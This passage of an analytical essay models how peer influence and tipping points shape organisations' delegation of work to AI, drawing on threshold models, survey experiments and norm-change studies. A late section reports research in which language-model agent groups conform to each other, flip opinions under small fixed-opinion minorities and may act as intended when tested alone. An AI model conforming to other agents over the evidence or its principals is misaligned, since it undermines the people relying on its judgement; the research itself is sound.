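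Almirall and colleagues began with 1 per cent of firms digital. They counted a run as a cascade if at least half the firms ended up digital, adoption went from 10 to 50 per cent within 45 periods, and it rose by at least two percentage points in at least one period.

| Adoption rule | Median final adoption | Cascade probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance per period | 50% | 0.00 |
| Copying the crowd | 1.2% | 0.00 |
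| Copying successful peers | 90% | 0.99 |

Almirall and colleagues conclude that the technology in their model spreads because visibly successful firms have it, and that being common is not enough. This is plausible as a description of managers, but much of the difference between copying the crowd and copying successful peers comes from how many adopters each rule requires. The average threshold was 0.70 and firms had about four neighbours, so a typical firm copying the crowd needed three digital neighbours when only one firm in a hundred was digital. A firm copying successful peers might need only one. Digital firms grew ten times as fast as the others on average, so a firm's only more successful neighbour could easily be digital, which made the digital share of its more successful neighbours 100 per cent.

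When Almirall and colleagues required two successful digital neighbours instead of one, the cascade probability fell from 0.99 to 0.00. It also fell to 0.00 when they divided the number of successful digital neighbours by the total number of neighbours. With four links and only one successful digital neighbour required, copying winners was in effect a simple contagion.

Watts's condition also suggests why copying the crowd failed. One firm in ten was a low-threshold pioneer, and even if each pioneer needed only one digital neighbour, the growth factor would be about 0.3 to 0.4. In Watts's network, which has the same average of four links, copying the crowd produces cascades at a threshold of 0.18. The simulation therefore shows that bandwagons rarely start when thresholds are high and adopters are few, but they could still start under other conditions.

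In larger neighbourhoods, the rule behaved more like complex contagion. After recalibrating the model, Almirall and colleagues found that firms with 20 neighbours typically adopted after seeing about nine successful digital firms, and firms with 50 neighbours after seeing about 25. With 50 neighbours, even the rule requiring two examples set off cascades in roughly 53 to 68 per cent of runs, once about 0.5 to 2 per cent of firms started out digital. At 100 neighbours or more, cascades disappeared under the original rule. A larger neighbourhood contains more successful conventional firms, which dilute the digital share. This is a likelier cause than the limits of human attention, to which Almirall and colleagues relate the ceiling, because the simulated firms have no such limits.

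### At the edge of the cascade region

The likelihood of a cascade depended heavily on the layout of the network. Almirall and colleagues started with a network in which firms watched only nearby firms, then redirected some of the links at random while keeping an average of four links per firm. There were almost no cascades with up to 20 per cent of links redirected. The probability of a cascade was 0.48 at 40 per cent and 0.94 at 100 per cent, and they put the midpoint of this rise at about 41 per cent.

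Redirecting links shortens the paths between firms and also breaks up clusters, so the simulation cannot separate the two effects. Almirall and colleagues call the combination network reach. Reach helped a lot, which fits Centola and Macy's argument, because with four links one example was often enough for a firm to adopt. The position of the first adopters also mattered. On a network with 40 per cent of links redirected, cascades followed in 16 per cent of runs when the first adopters formed one cluster, 47 per cent when they were scattered at random, and 86 per cent when they were the best-connected firms.

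Almirall and colleagues chose the settings behind these figures to make differences visible. They used an average threshold of 0.70, four links and, for most experiments, an initial digital share of 0.3 per cent because this combination lies at the edge of the region where cascades occur. With six links and 0.5 per cent of firms digital at the start, cascades were too common for a useful comparison. A probability such as 0.48 is therefore weak evidence of how often real industries tip, because few of them may be near that edge.

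The spread of thresholds mattered at this edge, as it does in Granovetter's bell curve. When all firms had the same threshold of 0.70, 20 per cent of runs became cascades, compared with 99 per cent when thresholds varied widely around the same average. Almirall and colleagues also compared a small minority of receptive firms with a general lowering of thresholds, keeping the total change in thresholds equal. The minority was a slightly better trigger when the change was small (0.40 against 0.37) and a clearly worse one when it was larger (0.74 against 1.00).

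The tenfold growth advantage is harder to accept for delegation. With less variable returns, the cascade probability was 0.89 at a fivefold advantage, 0.60 at threefold and 0.08 at twofold. An insurer that hands its claims to AI may cut its costs, but that alone is unlikely to make it grow even twice as fast as its rivals, and outsiders would struggle to tell which part of its success came from AI. Copying winners better explains the spread of whole business models than the delegation of one back-office function.

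### When organisations can stop

Adoption is permanent in Arthur's and Watts's models, in Granovetter's basic model, and in the main simulations by Almirall and colleagues. That assumption is reasonable for a riot that lasts an evening, but not for delegation over several years.

A model that treats adoption as permanent can appear to show hysteresis even when the industry has only one stable state at each price. In the industry with scattered thresholds, 10 per cent of firms always delegate, 30 per cent never do, and delegation settles at 25 per cent. If a price cut raises the share that always delegates to 20 per cent, delegation rises to 40 per cent. If the price then goes back up, delegation returns to 25 per cent when firms are free to stop, but stays at 40 per cent in a model with permanent adoption.

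A cascade alone therefore does not show hysteresis. The test is to let firms leave, return the driver to its old value and see whether delegation stays high. Wiedermann and colleagues find hysteresis in their equation, where participation can fall as well as rise, but people in their simulated network can join and never leave. Almirall and colleagues tried a version in which firms could abandon the technology, and cascades were about as common, with a probability of 0.55 compared with 0.47 when firms could not abandon it. They report no run in which the digital advantage shrank after most firms had adopted.

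If firms can stop delegating, their threshold for stopping may differ from their threshold for starting. A firm may begin to delegate because its competitors' choices suggest that AI works. After a year it has its own results, and it may continue even if its competitors stop. Another firm may delegate only because it fears falling behind, and it loses that reason if its rivals return to human staff. The first kind of firm makes high delegation persist whatever other firms do, much as a switching cost does, so only the second kind supports bistability through F.

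The model also assumes that a firm which delegates at one level of adoption would do so at any higher level. Granovetter gives a counterexample: a stranger avoids an empty restaurant, but also a packed one with a long wait. A bank might start using AI advisers when a third of its rivals have them, then go back to human advisers when nearly all do, because customers who want a person have few other banks to choose from. Such firms flatten F at high levels of adoption or make it slope downwards. With enough of them, delegation could swing up and down without settling.

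### What would make a threshold measurable

Granovetter proposed inferring thresholds from the order in which people adopt. If a farmer is the eleventh in a village to plant a new crop, their threshold is ten. He admitted that this is circular, because any order of adoption fits some set of thresholds. The method tests the threshold model only if researchers relate the thresholds to people's characteristics and then predict adoption somewhere else.

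Granovetter reports that in 1977 David Dozier estimated adoption thresholds from records of when women in 18 Korean villages first used family planning, then used them to predict adoption in five other villages. When the women's characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods. When they explained just over half, the predictions became much better, and many were almost exactly right. Granovetter advises caution because some of the characteristics could not be measured before the period under study and were closely tied to adoption itself.

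Similar data now exist for AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) records when public firms first adopted OpenAI's product for large organisations and relates adoption to the firms' characteristics. For example, firms with a larger stock of past spending on sales and administration per employee were more likely to adopt. The dates show the order in which firms adopted, but not whether a firm was responding to other firms or to a better product.

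The distinction matters because improvements in AI distort thresholds read in this way, just as they can make feedback look stronger than it is. Suppose 20 per cent of firms in an industry use AI, a much better model comes out, and another 30 per cent adopt AI within the month. In monthly records, all the new adopters would appear to have a threshold of about 20 per cent, so F would look very steep even if no firm had noticed what the others were doing. Wiedermann and colleagues point to a second source of error: people may join late because they are at the edge of the network, where they see few others act, and not because they are reluctant.

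Experiments can separate a firm's response to its peers from its response to the technology. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 3,000 Italian firms and told a random half how many of their competitors had adopted AI and robotics. Firms had underestimated adoption by 24.6 percentage points on average. When a firm expected one more percentage point of its competitors to adopt, its own planned adoption of robotics rose by 0.704 points. The effect on AI adoption was not statistically significant, although the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

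The robotics figure is close to a direct estimate of the slope of F. If the slope were 0.704 everywhere, each initial adopter would lead to about 3.4 adoptions in total, and there would be only one stable state. But the figure is an average over many industries and describes plans made at current levels of adoption. An industry with tightly bunched thresholds could have a slope above one even though the average is lower, or the slope could first exceed one at a level of adoption that no industry has yet reached.

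*Innovation without Borders* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), which reports a similar experiment with about 3,300 firms in twelve EU countries, did find an effect for AI. Raising the share of domestic peers that a firm expected to invest in AI by one percentage point increased the share of its own investment it planned to spend on AI by 0.570 points. Expectations about foreign firms had no significant effect, so the peers that matter seem to be domestic. The 0.570 measures a change in planned spending, not in the number of adopters, so it is not a slope of F. A firm that already uses AI can spend more on it without adding to the number of adopters.

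Plans may also not lead to adoption. The economist Manuel Menkhoff gave German firms information about both the productivity gains from AI and its adoption in their industry. A year later, AI adoption was more likely in firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This is better evidence about behaviour, but because firms received both kinds of information, we can't tell how much of the effect came from learning about other firms.

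To estimate a threshold rather than an average response, researchers could ask similar firms whether they would delegate a specific task if a given share of their competitors did, and vary that share across firms. The shares would have to be presented as hypothetical, since only one can be true, and firms may misjudge what they would do. Firms that already delegate would need to be asked how many competitors would have to go back to human staff before they did too. These experiments mostly told firms that adoption was higher than they thought, which cannot show when firms would go back.

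## How strong must peer influence be before organisations' AI use has two equilibria?

Finding out every organisation's threshold is rarely practical, so economists usually assume a shape for the distribution of thresholds and estimate the few numbers that describe it. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, built the standard model of this type, which covers any choice between two options where people want to do what others do. They showed that such a choice has several equilibria once the influence of other people's behaviour exceeds a certain strength. An equilibrium here is a level of adoption that results when everyone expects it.

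### A private part and a conformity part

Suppose each organisation in an industry chooses whether to use AI to answer complaints. Let ω be 1 for an organisation that uses AI and −1 for one that does not, and let m be the average of ω. Then m is −1 if nobody uses AI, 0 if half do and 1 if everyone does, and the share using AI is x = (1 + m)/2. Each organisation's payoff is

hω + Jmω + ε(ω)

The private part, h, is the driver. It is positive if AI suits a typical organisation better than human staff do, leaving aside what others choose. The conformity part, J, measures how strongly the average choice influences each organisation. This influence could come from customers who expect instant replies, from auditors who distrust unusual arrangements, or from AI agents that copy one another if managers leave the decision to them. The last term, ε, covers whatever is particular to one organisation,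 such as a bad experience with an earlier chatbot.

Using AI therefore brings a gain of 2h + 2Jm, plus or minus a random amount. Brock and Durlauf give the random amounts a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. Its narrowness is β, so a high β means that organisations differ little. The probability that an organisation uses AI is then

1/(1 + e^(−2β(h + Jm)))

The average choice is this probability minus the probability of not using AI, which simplifies to

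m = tanh(βh + βJm)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and has its steepest slope, which is one, at zero.

Plotted against m, the left side of this equation is a straight line with slope one, and the right side is an S-curve whose slope never exceeds βJ. The curve crosses the line only once if βJ is one or less. It crosses three times if βJ is above one and h is close enough to zero to keep the steep part of the curve near the line. The two outer crossings are stable states, and the middle one is the tipping share.

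This is a threshold model with a smooth distribution of thresholds. An organisation uses AI once its gain is positive, and the gain rises with the share of adopters, m, so each organisation has a threshold value of m above which it uses AI. These thresholds have a mean of 1/2 − h/(2J) and a standard deviation of about 0.45/(βJ). Their peak density is βJ, which is the largest number of further adoptions that one more adopter can induce. The condition βJ > 1 is therefore the same as the earlier requirement that one more adopter can induce more than one further adoption.

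Two equilibria require strong peer influence. The gain from using AI must be greater when everyone else uses it than when nobody else does, by more than about 2.2 times the standard deviation of the private gains. If private gains vary across insurers with a standard deviation of €5,000 a year, AI would have to be worth at least about €11,000 a year more to each insurer when all the others use it than when none do.

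### Seven per cent or ninety-three per cent

With βJ = 1.5 and h = 0, the equation holds when m is −0.86, 0 or 0.86. The stable shares are about 7 and 93 per cent, and the tipping share is 50 per cent. Both stable shares are far from the 50 per cent of organisations that would use AI if they ignored one another.

A fold point occurs where the S-curve just touches the line. The slope of the curve there, βJ(1 − m²), must equal one, so m = ±√(1 − 1/βJ), which is ±0.577 in this example. Putting −0.577 into the equation gives βh = 0.21. Two stable states therefore exist only while βh lies within about 0.21 of zero. As βh rises from zero to that limit, use in the low state rises from 7 to 21 per cent, and the state's recovery rate falls from 0.61 to zero. Past the limit, only the high state remains, with use at about 96 per cent. If βh then falls, the high state lasts until −0.21, where use drops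 from 79 to 4 per cent.

We can gauge the width of this range by converting βh into the private share, which is the share of organisations that would use AI without peer influence. A βh of 0.21 corresponds to a private share of 60 per cent, and −0.21 to 40 per cent.

| βJ | Stable shares when h = 0 | Range of private shares with two stable states |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% and 83% | 47% to 53% |
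| 1.5 | 7% and 93% | 40% to 60% |
| 2 | 2% and 98% | 26% to 74% |
| 3 | 0.3% and 99.7% | 7% to 93% |

When βJ is only slightly above one, the range of conditions with two equilibria is so narrow that a steady fall in the price of AI would soon move an industry through it. The industry's AI use would still jump, but its level would depend on past use for only a short time.

### When AI already pays for itself

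If 80 per cent of organisations would use AI without any peer influence, a βJ of 1.5 gives only one stable state, with 99 per cent of organisations using AI. Two stable states would require a βJ above 2.2, or above 2.7 if that share were 90 per cent. So if AI's private benefit is already large for most organisations but only 20 per cent of them use it, adoption is probably still rising, slowed by old contracts, budgets or unfamiliarity, rather than settled in a low stable state. A subsidy would then speed up the shift without changing where it ends, and a temporary ban would only delay it.

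However, AI use can be low even when its private benefit isn't. In the example with βJ = 1.5, just before the low state disappears, 60 per cent of organisations would use AI if left to themselves, but only 21 per cent do. Conformity pulls organisations towards what most others do, so it holds AI use down as long as most of them rely on people.

### Firms that move together

The strength of peer influence, J, is hard to measure because organisations can adopt AI together without influencing one another. Hospitals in the same city may make similar choices because they have similar sizes and budgets, or they may all buy a scan-reading product in the same month because a regulator has approved it.

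Even with no hidden similarities or common shocks, peer influence is hard to identify because of what the economist Charles Manski in 1993 called the reflection problem. Suppose that within any region, hospitals with digital records are 40 percentage points more likely to use AI than hospitals without them. Across regions, each extra 10 points of hospitals with digital records goes with 8 extra points of AI use, of which the hospitals' own records explain only 4. One possible explanation is that hospitals copy one another's use of AI, with a slope of 0.5, which doubles the original 4 points. Another is that hospitals do not copy one another, but AI works better for a hospital when its neighbours have digital records to share. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, because a region's average AI use follows directly from the average characteristics of its hospitals, but only the first involves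 feedback from one hospital's AI use to another's.

The problem is worst in models where each effect is a straight line. An S-curve helps because copying then makes the relationship between characteristics and average use curved, which the effect of neighbours' records need not do. This works only if the curve is the right one, and it doesn't remove hidden common causes. Blume, Brock and colleagues reviewed methods for identifying social influence and judged that a mature "social econometrics" had yet to emerge.

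A better solution is to find something that changes the behaviour of an organisation's peers without affecting the organisation directly. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the economist J. Lin of electronic medical records in American hospitals, which used hospital chains for this purpose. Conditions in one city can affect what a chain does in another, and so change the peer behaviour that a competitor there faces.

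### Smoking in 41 schools

Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, fitted extended versions of the Brock–Durlauf model to smoking among American teenagers. The data came from a 1994–95 national survey that recorded the friendships and habits of pupils in grades seven to twelve. Bisin and colleagues took each school's actual smoking rate as its equilibrium and estimated how strongly friends and schoolmates influenced each pupil. They then used the estimates to calculate the other equilibria each school could have had.

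Bisin and colleagues found more than one equilibrium in 40 of the 41 schools, but smoking was on average only about 15 per cent higher than if every school had been in its lowest equilibrium. Peer influence made a much larger difference, keeping smoking about 70 per cent below what it would have been if pupils had ignored one another. The model predicts this when most pupils do not smoke, although Bisin and colleagues call it surprising. The result closely resembles the industry where 60 per cent of organisations would use AI without peer influence and 21 per cent do.

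I would not put much weight on the 40 schools as evidence that a school can move from one equilibrium to the other, because nobody observed one doing so. Bisin and colleagues inferred the alternative equilibria by extending an estimated curve to smoking rates that the school did not have. They also did not account for hidden factors that pupils share, such as a nearby shop that sells cigarettes to minors, so their estimate of peer influence would include the effects of those factors. Preliminary results from their follow-up work suggested that allowing for how pupils sort themselves into groups would not reduce the estimated influence by much.

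### Engineers at one company

The largest peer effect for AI comes from a single firm, Microsoft. Its researchers Emerson Murphy-Hill, Jenna Butler and Alexandra Savelieva studied what happened when the company offered command-line coding agents to tens of thousands of its engineers in early 2026. According to LeadDev, an outlet for software managers, an engineer's odds of trying the tool were 216 per cent higher if more than a quarter of their skip-level peers (colleagues who share the same manager's manager) used it.

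In the Brock–Durlauf model, a rise of Δx in the share of peers using AI multiplies the odds by e^(4βJ·Δx), so we can calculate βJ from an odds ratio. If the share of peers using AI was 30 percentage points higher for the engineers with many users around them than for the others, the odds ratio of 3.16 implies a βJ of 0.96. A difference of 20 points would imply a βJ of 1.4, and a difference of 40 points would imply 0.7.

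That estimate is close to the required strength, but it is probably too high. Engineers under the same senior manager often work on similar code and hear the same encouragement from above, so they would try the same tools even if they never spoke to one another. LeadDev also reports that whether engineers kept using the agent depended on how well it fitted their work, so peer influence on trying a tool is weak evidence of whether people will rely on it.

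### Telling firms about their rivals

The Italian survey experiment removes the reflection problem because it chose at random which firms learned their competitors' adoption rates, so those firms did not differ systematically from the rest in size, management or exposure to shocks. For each percentage point by which a firm had underestimated its competitors' adoption, the information raised its forecast of their future adoption by 0.339 points. It raised the probability that the firm planned to use generative AI by only 0.023 points. Dividing the second number by the first gives a slope of about 0.07.

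The European experiment provides a comparable estimate for AI. Its main result was about the share of investment going to AI, but Baumann and colleagues also estimated the effect on whether a firm planned to invest in AI at all. The ranges below are calculated from the standard errors in the two papers.

| Experiment | Planned choice | Slope | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen and colleagues | Use predictive AI | 0.02 | −0.46 to 0.50 |
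| Cullen and colleagues | Use generative AI | 0.07 | −0.39 to 0.52 |
| Cullen and colleagues | Use robotics | 0.70 | 0.31 to 1.10 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Invest anything in AI | 0.54 | −0.22 to 1.31 |

All four estimates are below 1. The two Italian ranges for AI are also entirely below 1, but the ranges for robotics and for European investment include it. Among Italian firms with a below-median market share, the slope for robotics was 0.93, with a range from 0.28 to 1.57, so some groups of firms may be near the limit of 1 for robotics.

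A slope below one does not rule out two states, because every stable state has a slope below one. With βJ = 1.5 and h = 0, the same experiment on an industry resting at 7 per cent would measure a slope of 0.39. In the model, the slope equals βJ when half of the firms choose AI and is lower at any other share. About half of the Italian firms without the information planned to use each type of AI by 2027, so the experiment measured the slope near its maximum. Even if the true planned share were 20 per cent in some industries and 80 per cent in the others, the upper limit for generative AI would imply a βJ of only about 0.8. For robotics, which about 38 per cent of those firms planned to use, the central estimate implies a βJ of about 0.75 and the upper limit implies about 1.2, so two states remain possible for robotics.

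The Italian survey may have hidden part of the effect on AI because it grouped AI and robotics together when asking about competitors' use. A manufacturer told that many rivals have "advanced technologies" may have thought mainly of robots. Cullen and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference: most firms were still only experimenting with AI, so matching competitors' use of it seemed less urgent.

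The slopes may also overstate J because they combine two effects. Firms fear falling behind, which belongs in J, but they also learn from competitors that AI works, which changes their estimate of h. The evidence on which effect matters more is mixed. Fear of falling behind should be stronger where many firms compete, and Baumann and colleagues found larger effects in less concentrated markets. Cullen and colleagues found the opposite for robotics, and neither difference is reliable. Menkhoff's *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* reports that German firms already using AI cut their prices when they learned about competitors' adoption, which looks like a response to competition. Firms not yet using AI became more optimistic about their business, which is hard to explain by fear of falling behind.

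In the European Central Bank's edition of their paper, Baumann and colleagues say that gaps between countries with high and low adoption are likely to be self-reinforcing, since firms respond mainly to domestic peers. With a slope of 0.54, peer influence would widen an underlying difference of 10 percentage points to about 22, but the gap would close if the underlying difference disappeared. The gap could sustain itself only if the slope were above one somewhere between the two countries' levels of adoption.

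The Italian data give another reason to doubt that general AI use has two equilibria. Firms that received no information expected only 19 per cent of their competitors to use AI or robotics by 2027, yet about half of them planned to use generative AI, so about half had a threshold below 19 per cent. With thresholds centred that low, the model has two stable states only if their standard deviation is below about 9 percentage points, which means a βJ above 5. Raising expected adoption among competitors by one percentage point would then lead about another 5 per cent of firms to adopt, ten times the upper limit from the experiment.

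But these plans include small trials, and a firm that wants to try generative AI may still want people to decide its insurance claims. The private incentive to delegate those decisions could still be near neutral, and J could be larger if courts or regulators judge each insurer by what is usual in the industry. A government agency has no competitors to take its customers, so most of its J would have to come from being judged in a similar way.

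## Do experiments on changing social norms apply to delegation?

Social norms influence whether an organisation delegates to AI when courts, clients or colleagues judge it by what is usual. Surveys usually record an industry under only one norm, so they cannot show whether a different norm could hold under the same conditions. In an experiment, researchers can let a group settle on a norm, apply a known amount of pressure against it and see whether it changes.

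### Ten groups and one face

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, each player and a random partner saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both gained $0.10 if the names matched and lost $0.10 if they differed. Players saw only their own partner's answer and did not know the size of their group. They had no incentive to care what the whole group did, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

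Planted participants then typed the same new name in every round, whatever their partners did. The groups were arranged in five pairs, with a planted minority below 25 per cent in one group and 25 per cent or more in the other. By the end, an average of 6 per cent of the ordinary participants used the new name in the groups with smaller minorities, compared with at least 72 per cent in every group with a larger one. The largest minority that failed to establish the new name was 21 per cent, and in one pair the successful minority had just one more person than the one that failed.

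### What the 25 per cent measures

The 25 per cent is a fold point, though it sounds like a tipping share. The driver is the planted participants' share of the group. These participants never change their answer, so they correspond to the firms in the invented hiring industry that delegate regardless of what others do.

In the model that Centola and colleagues used to predict the result, each ordinary participant remembers the last 12 names they heard and uses the most common one. Let G(x) be the chance that the new name wins such a count when it makes up a share x of all answers, and let c be the planted share. Then

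F(x) = c + (1 − c)·G(x)

With nobody planted, both names are stable and the tipping share is 50 per cent. With 20 per cent planted, the new name settles at about 21 per cent of answers and takes over only if something pushes it past about 40 per cent. When the planted share reaches 24.2 per cent, these two levels meet at about 32 per cent of answers. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, the critical size for large groups is also 24.2 per cent.

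The result depends on people remembering 12 rounds, an estimate based on how they played. If they remembered only four, a minority of just over 10 per cent would be enough, and if they remembered 100, it would take about 40 per cent. The result also depends on the two names being equally good. If people valued agreement on the new name twice as much as agreement on the old one, a minority of less than 10 per cent would succeed. Centola and colleagues therefore say they do not expect 25 per cent to be universal.

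The measured critical mass also depends partly on how long a study runs. In their simulations, minorities of between 25 and 30 per cent sometimes had not won after 45 rounds, the average length of the experiment, but nearly always had after 100. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates committed minorities that move around a network, and in many settings the new convention always wins eventually.

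Later experiments with people have more often varied the design than repeated it. In *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, Ye and colleagues (2021) put two to four programmed players into groups of 12, where everyone could see how many others had chosen each of two options. The programmed players first supported one option and then switched together. According to the review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), some groups followed quickly, some followed late and some never did. People tended to repeat their own last choice and to favour whichever option had just gained support.

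Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, studied minorities who were free to change their minds. In groups of about 28 students, they identified the seven whose views on a political question differed most coherently from the rest. As the students saw one another's answers, the two sides moved closer together, with the minority generally moving more. Nobody earned anything by agreeing, so this is not a failed replication of the naming experiment, but it suggests that a quarter of a group has much less influence when its members can change their minds. A firm that is only trying out AI resembles these students more than it resembles a planted participant.

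### Predicting which groups will tip

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tried to predict tipping from the incentives in a group. They assigned 1,020 students to 54 groups, most with 20 members, who repeatedly chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but one by one, people came to earn more from green, until practically everyone did. When partners chose different colours, each paid a penalty that rose with the number of people choosing the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

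Let b be the extra earnings from the preferred colour, p the maximum penalty and q the share choosing green. If the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour, a person who chooses green expects to lose p(1 − q)², because both the chance of a mismatch and the size of the penalty depend on 1 − q. Choosing blue costs pq². Green is then the better choice for someone who prefers it when b is more than p(1 − 2q), or

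q > 0.5 − 0.5·b/p

The right-hand side is the tipping share. Some people switch earlier because they believe their example will speed up the change. Andreoni and colleagues calculated that there would be enough of these people to bring about the change only if the tipping share was below about 35 per cent.

| Condition | Tipping share | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
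| Larger benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Reward for early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Information about typical preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The model predicted 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions, and it also fits all ten groups in the naming experiment. But in the other five conditions, 16 of 30 groups changed even though the tipping share was 43 per cent. Andreoni and colleagues attribute this to expectations, because after a poll people knew that others also wanted to switch. So the benefit and the penalty alone are not enough to predict when a group will tip, and expectations are much harder to measure in an industry than in a laboratory.

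Three of the smaller groups moved to green and three did not, under the same rules and incentives, which is also fairly direct evidence of bistability. The experimenters did not then make blue the better choice again, so the experiment does not measure hysteresis.

The participants who set their own penalties chose high ones and raised them over time. According to *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a VoxEU summary by the same researchers, people who preferred blue set high penalties first, and people who preferred green later did the same to avoid the cost of a messy transition. A profession that disciplines its own members could get stuck with a norm in the same way.

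### When the conformists are AI agents

AI agents can also form conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a version of the naming game with letters of the alphabet. Agents earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and each remembered its last five rounds. The instructions did not mention a group, but with each of the four models tested, the agents settled on one letter.

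The critical mass needed to overturn a letter ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. With one model, a group that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any planted agents, so only one of the two conventions was stable. The agents showed no preference between the letters in their first round, and the bias appeared only once they had a history. After two failed rounds, one model chose M 85 per cent of the time, but when the letters were swapped throughout that history, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.

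Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found an even clearer asymmetry between two words. A committed minority of 3 per cent could move a group from the first word to the second, but moving it back took more than 63 per cent. They also found that going through an intermediate convention can make a change easier, although such routes are rare.

Barrie and Törnberg objected to the first of these studies that language models may recognise the game from their training data and act out its known ending. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked identified the game as one against a single partner. There would also be no reason for a model acting out a known ending to give up an established convention when a minority opposed it. For delegation, the source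 of the conformity matters much less than whether agents also conform when doing real work that looks nothing like a textbook game, which these experiments do not test.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured conformity without a game. They showed an agent which of two opinions each of 49 others supported and asked which one it supported. They repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from tea or coffee to gun control. The answers followed the Brock–Durlauf equation closely, with a conformity strength β (equivalent to βJ for firms) and a bias h towards one opinion. A group can hold the opinion that its members are biased against only if β is above one and h is smaller in size than

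√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of the tanh function. For a β of 1.5 this limit, the fold point, is 0.14, which is a bias as strong as the pull of a 57 to 43 majority. For a β of 3 it is 0.43.

The share of opinion pairs that fell within the limit was more than 60 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a small Gemini model and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. In all those cases β was above one, whereas the Italian survey suggested that β was at most about 0.8 for firms' plans to use generative AI. Larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones from the same family, though the difference was pronounced in only one of three families.

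De Marzo and colleagues also tested whether a temporary push has a lasting effect. They added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 that was discussing gender and biological sex. The group changed sides and did not change back after the 35 left. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. In some other cases, fixed-opinion agents tipped a group even though they numbered less than 10 per cent of the ordinary agents.

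This is the clearest hysteresis in any of these experiments, but the agents had only other agents' opinions to go on. An agent that assesses an insurance claim also has the documents, which should often favour one answer strongly enough to take the group outside the limit. Small changes to the wording of the instructions also moved some opinion pairs across the limit.

Conventions among AI agents would change the delegation share if the agents decided who does the work, but most conventions would concern only how the agents do their own work. Suppose insurers let AI agents choose which claims go to a human assessor, and each agent can see what other insurers' agents do with similar claims. If all the agents are copies of one model, their thresholds are similar, which makes two stable states more likely than among firms with different costs. An update to the model could also change every agent's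 bias on the same day, so the driver could change suddenly rather than gradually.

Such a state should be easier to reverse than a human norm. The insurers could hide the other agents' choices from each agent or restart their agents with different information, and nobody can do either to the members of a profession. But the insurers would first have to notice the problem, and De Marzo and colleagues point out that each agent may behave as intended when tested alone.

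### An option that works for a lone user

In the naming game, a new name is worthless to someone who uses it alone. The derivation in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* shows how much depends on this. Let L be what an organisation loses by adopting when nobody else has, and W what it gains by adopting when everyone else has. Its adoption threshold is then

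L/(L + W)

In the naming game both amounts are 20 cents, the difference between winning and losing 10, so the threshold is one half.

If agreement on a new name becomes more valuable, W rises and the threshold falls, but it never reaches zero, because a lone user still loses. Better AI also reduces L, and once L is negative, the organisation adopts regardless of what others do. Such organisations act like the committed minority in the experiments. Centola and colleagues had to plant that minority, but a fall in the price of AI can create one. About half of the firms in the Italian survey planned to use generative AI even though they expected few competitors to do so. For general use, this minority may therefore already be larger than any critical mass in the experiments with people.

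Andreoni and colleagues' formula leads to the same conclusion, since the tipping share reaches zero when the private benefit equals the maximum penalty. In the first four conditions, 11 of the 12 groups that kept the old norm had a tipping share above about 35 per cent, which means the penalty was more than three times the benefit. A norm against delegation could keep AI use low for a long time under such conditions, but the penalties would have to be severe and keep increasing as AI improved.

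### Due care, signatures and AI-written work

Professional liability could produce penalties of that size. Suppose a hospital would save €300,000 a year by letting AI read routine scans without a radiologist. If a patient sues over a missed tumour, the court will ask what other hospitals do. The first hospital to delegate might expect an extra €1 million a year in legal costs, and the last one still relying on radiologists might face the same penalty. The formula then gives a tipping share of 35 per cent. If the saving grew to €1 million, penalties of this size could not keep hospitals from delegating.

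The details of the law can weaken this mechanism. Since *Bolam* (1957), English courts have generally not found a doctor negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. A respectable minority of hospitals could therefore make AI legally safe for the rest, long before most had adopted it. The same rule would protect hospitals that kept their radiologists, so both practices could continue side by side. Courts can also require a precaution before it becomes customary. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held the owners of two tugs liable for not having working radios, although most tugs had none. A similar ruling on AI could push hospitals to adopt it before a critical mass had done so.

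Signatures come closer to the naming game. If banks accept a property valuation only when a human valuer has signed it, an unsigned one is useless, however accurate. A bank that dropped this requirement would gain little if it could not sell its loans to others that still wanted a signature. Where a statute requires the signature, however, the norm cannot tip until the legislature changes the law. Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, note that legislation can trigger a change in norms but often results from changing attitudes.

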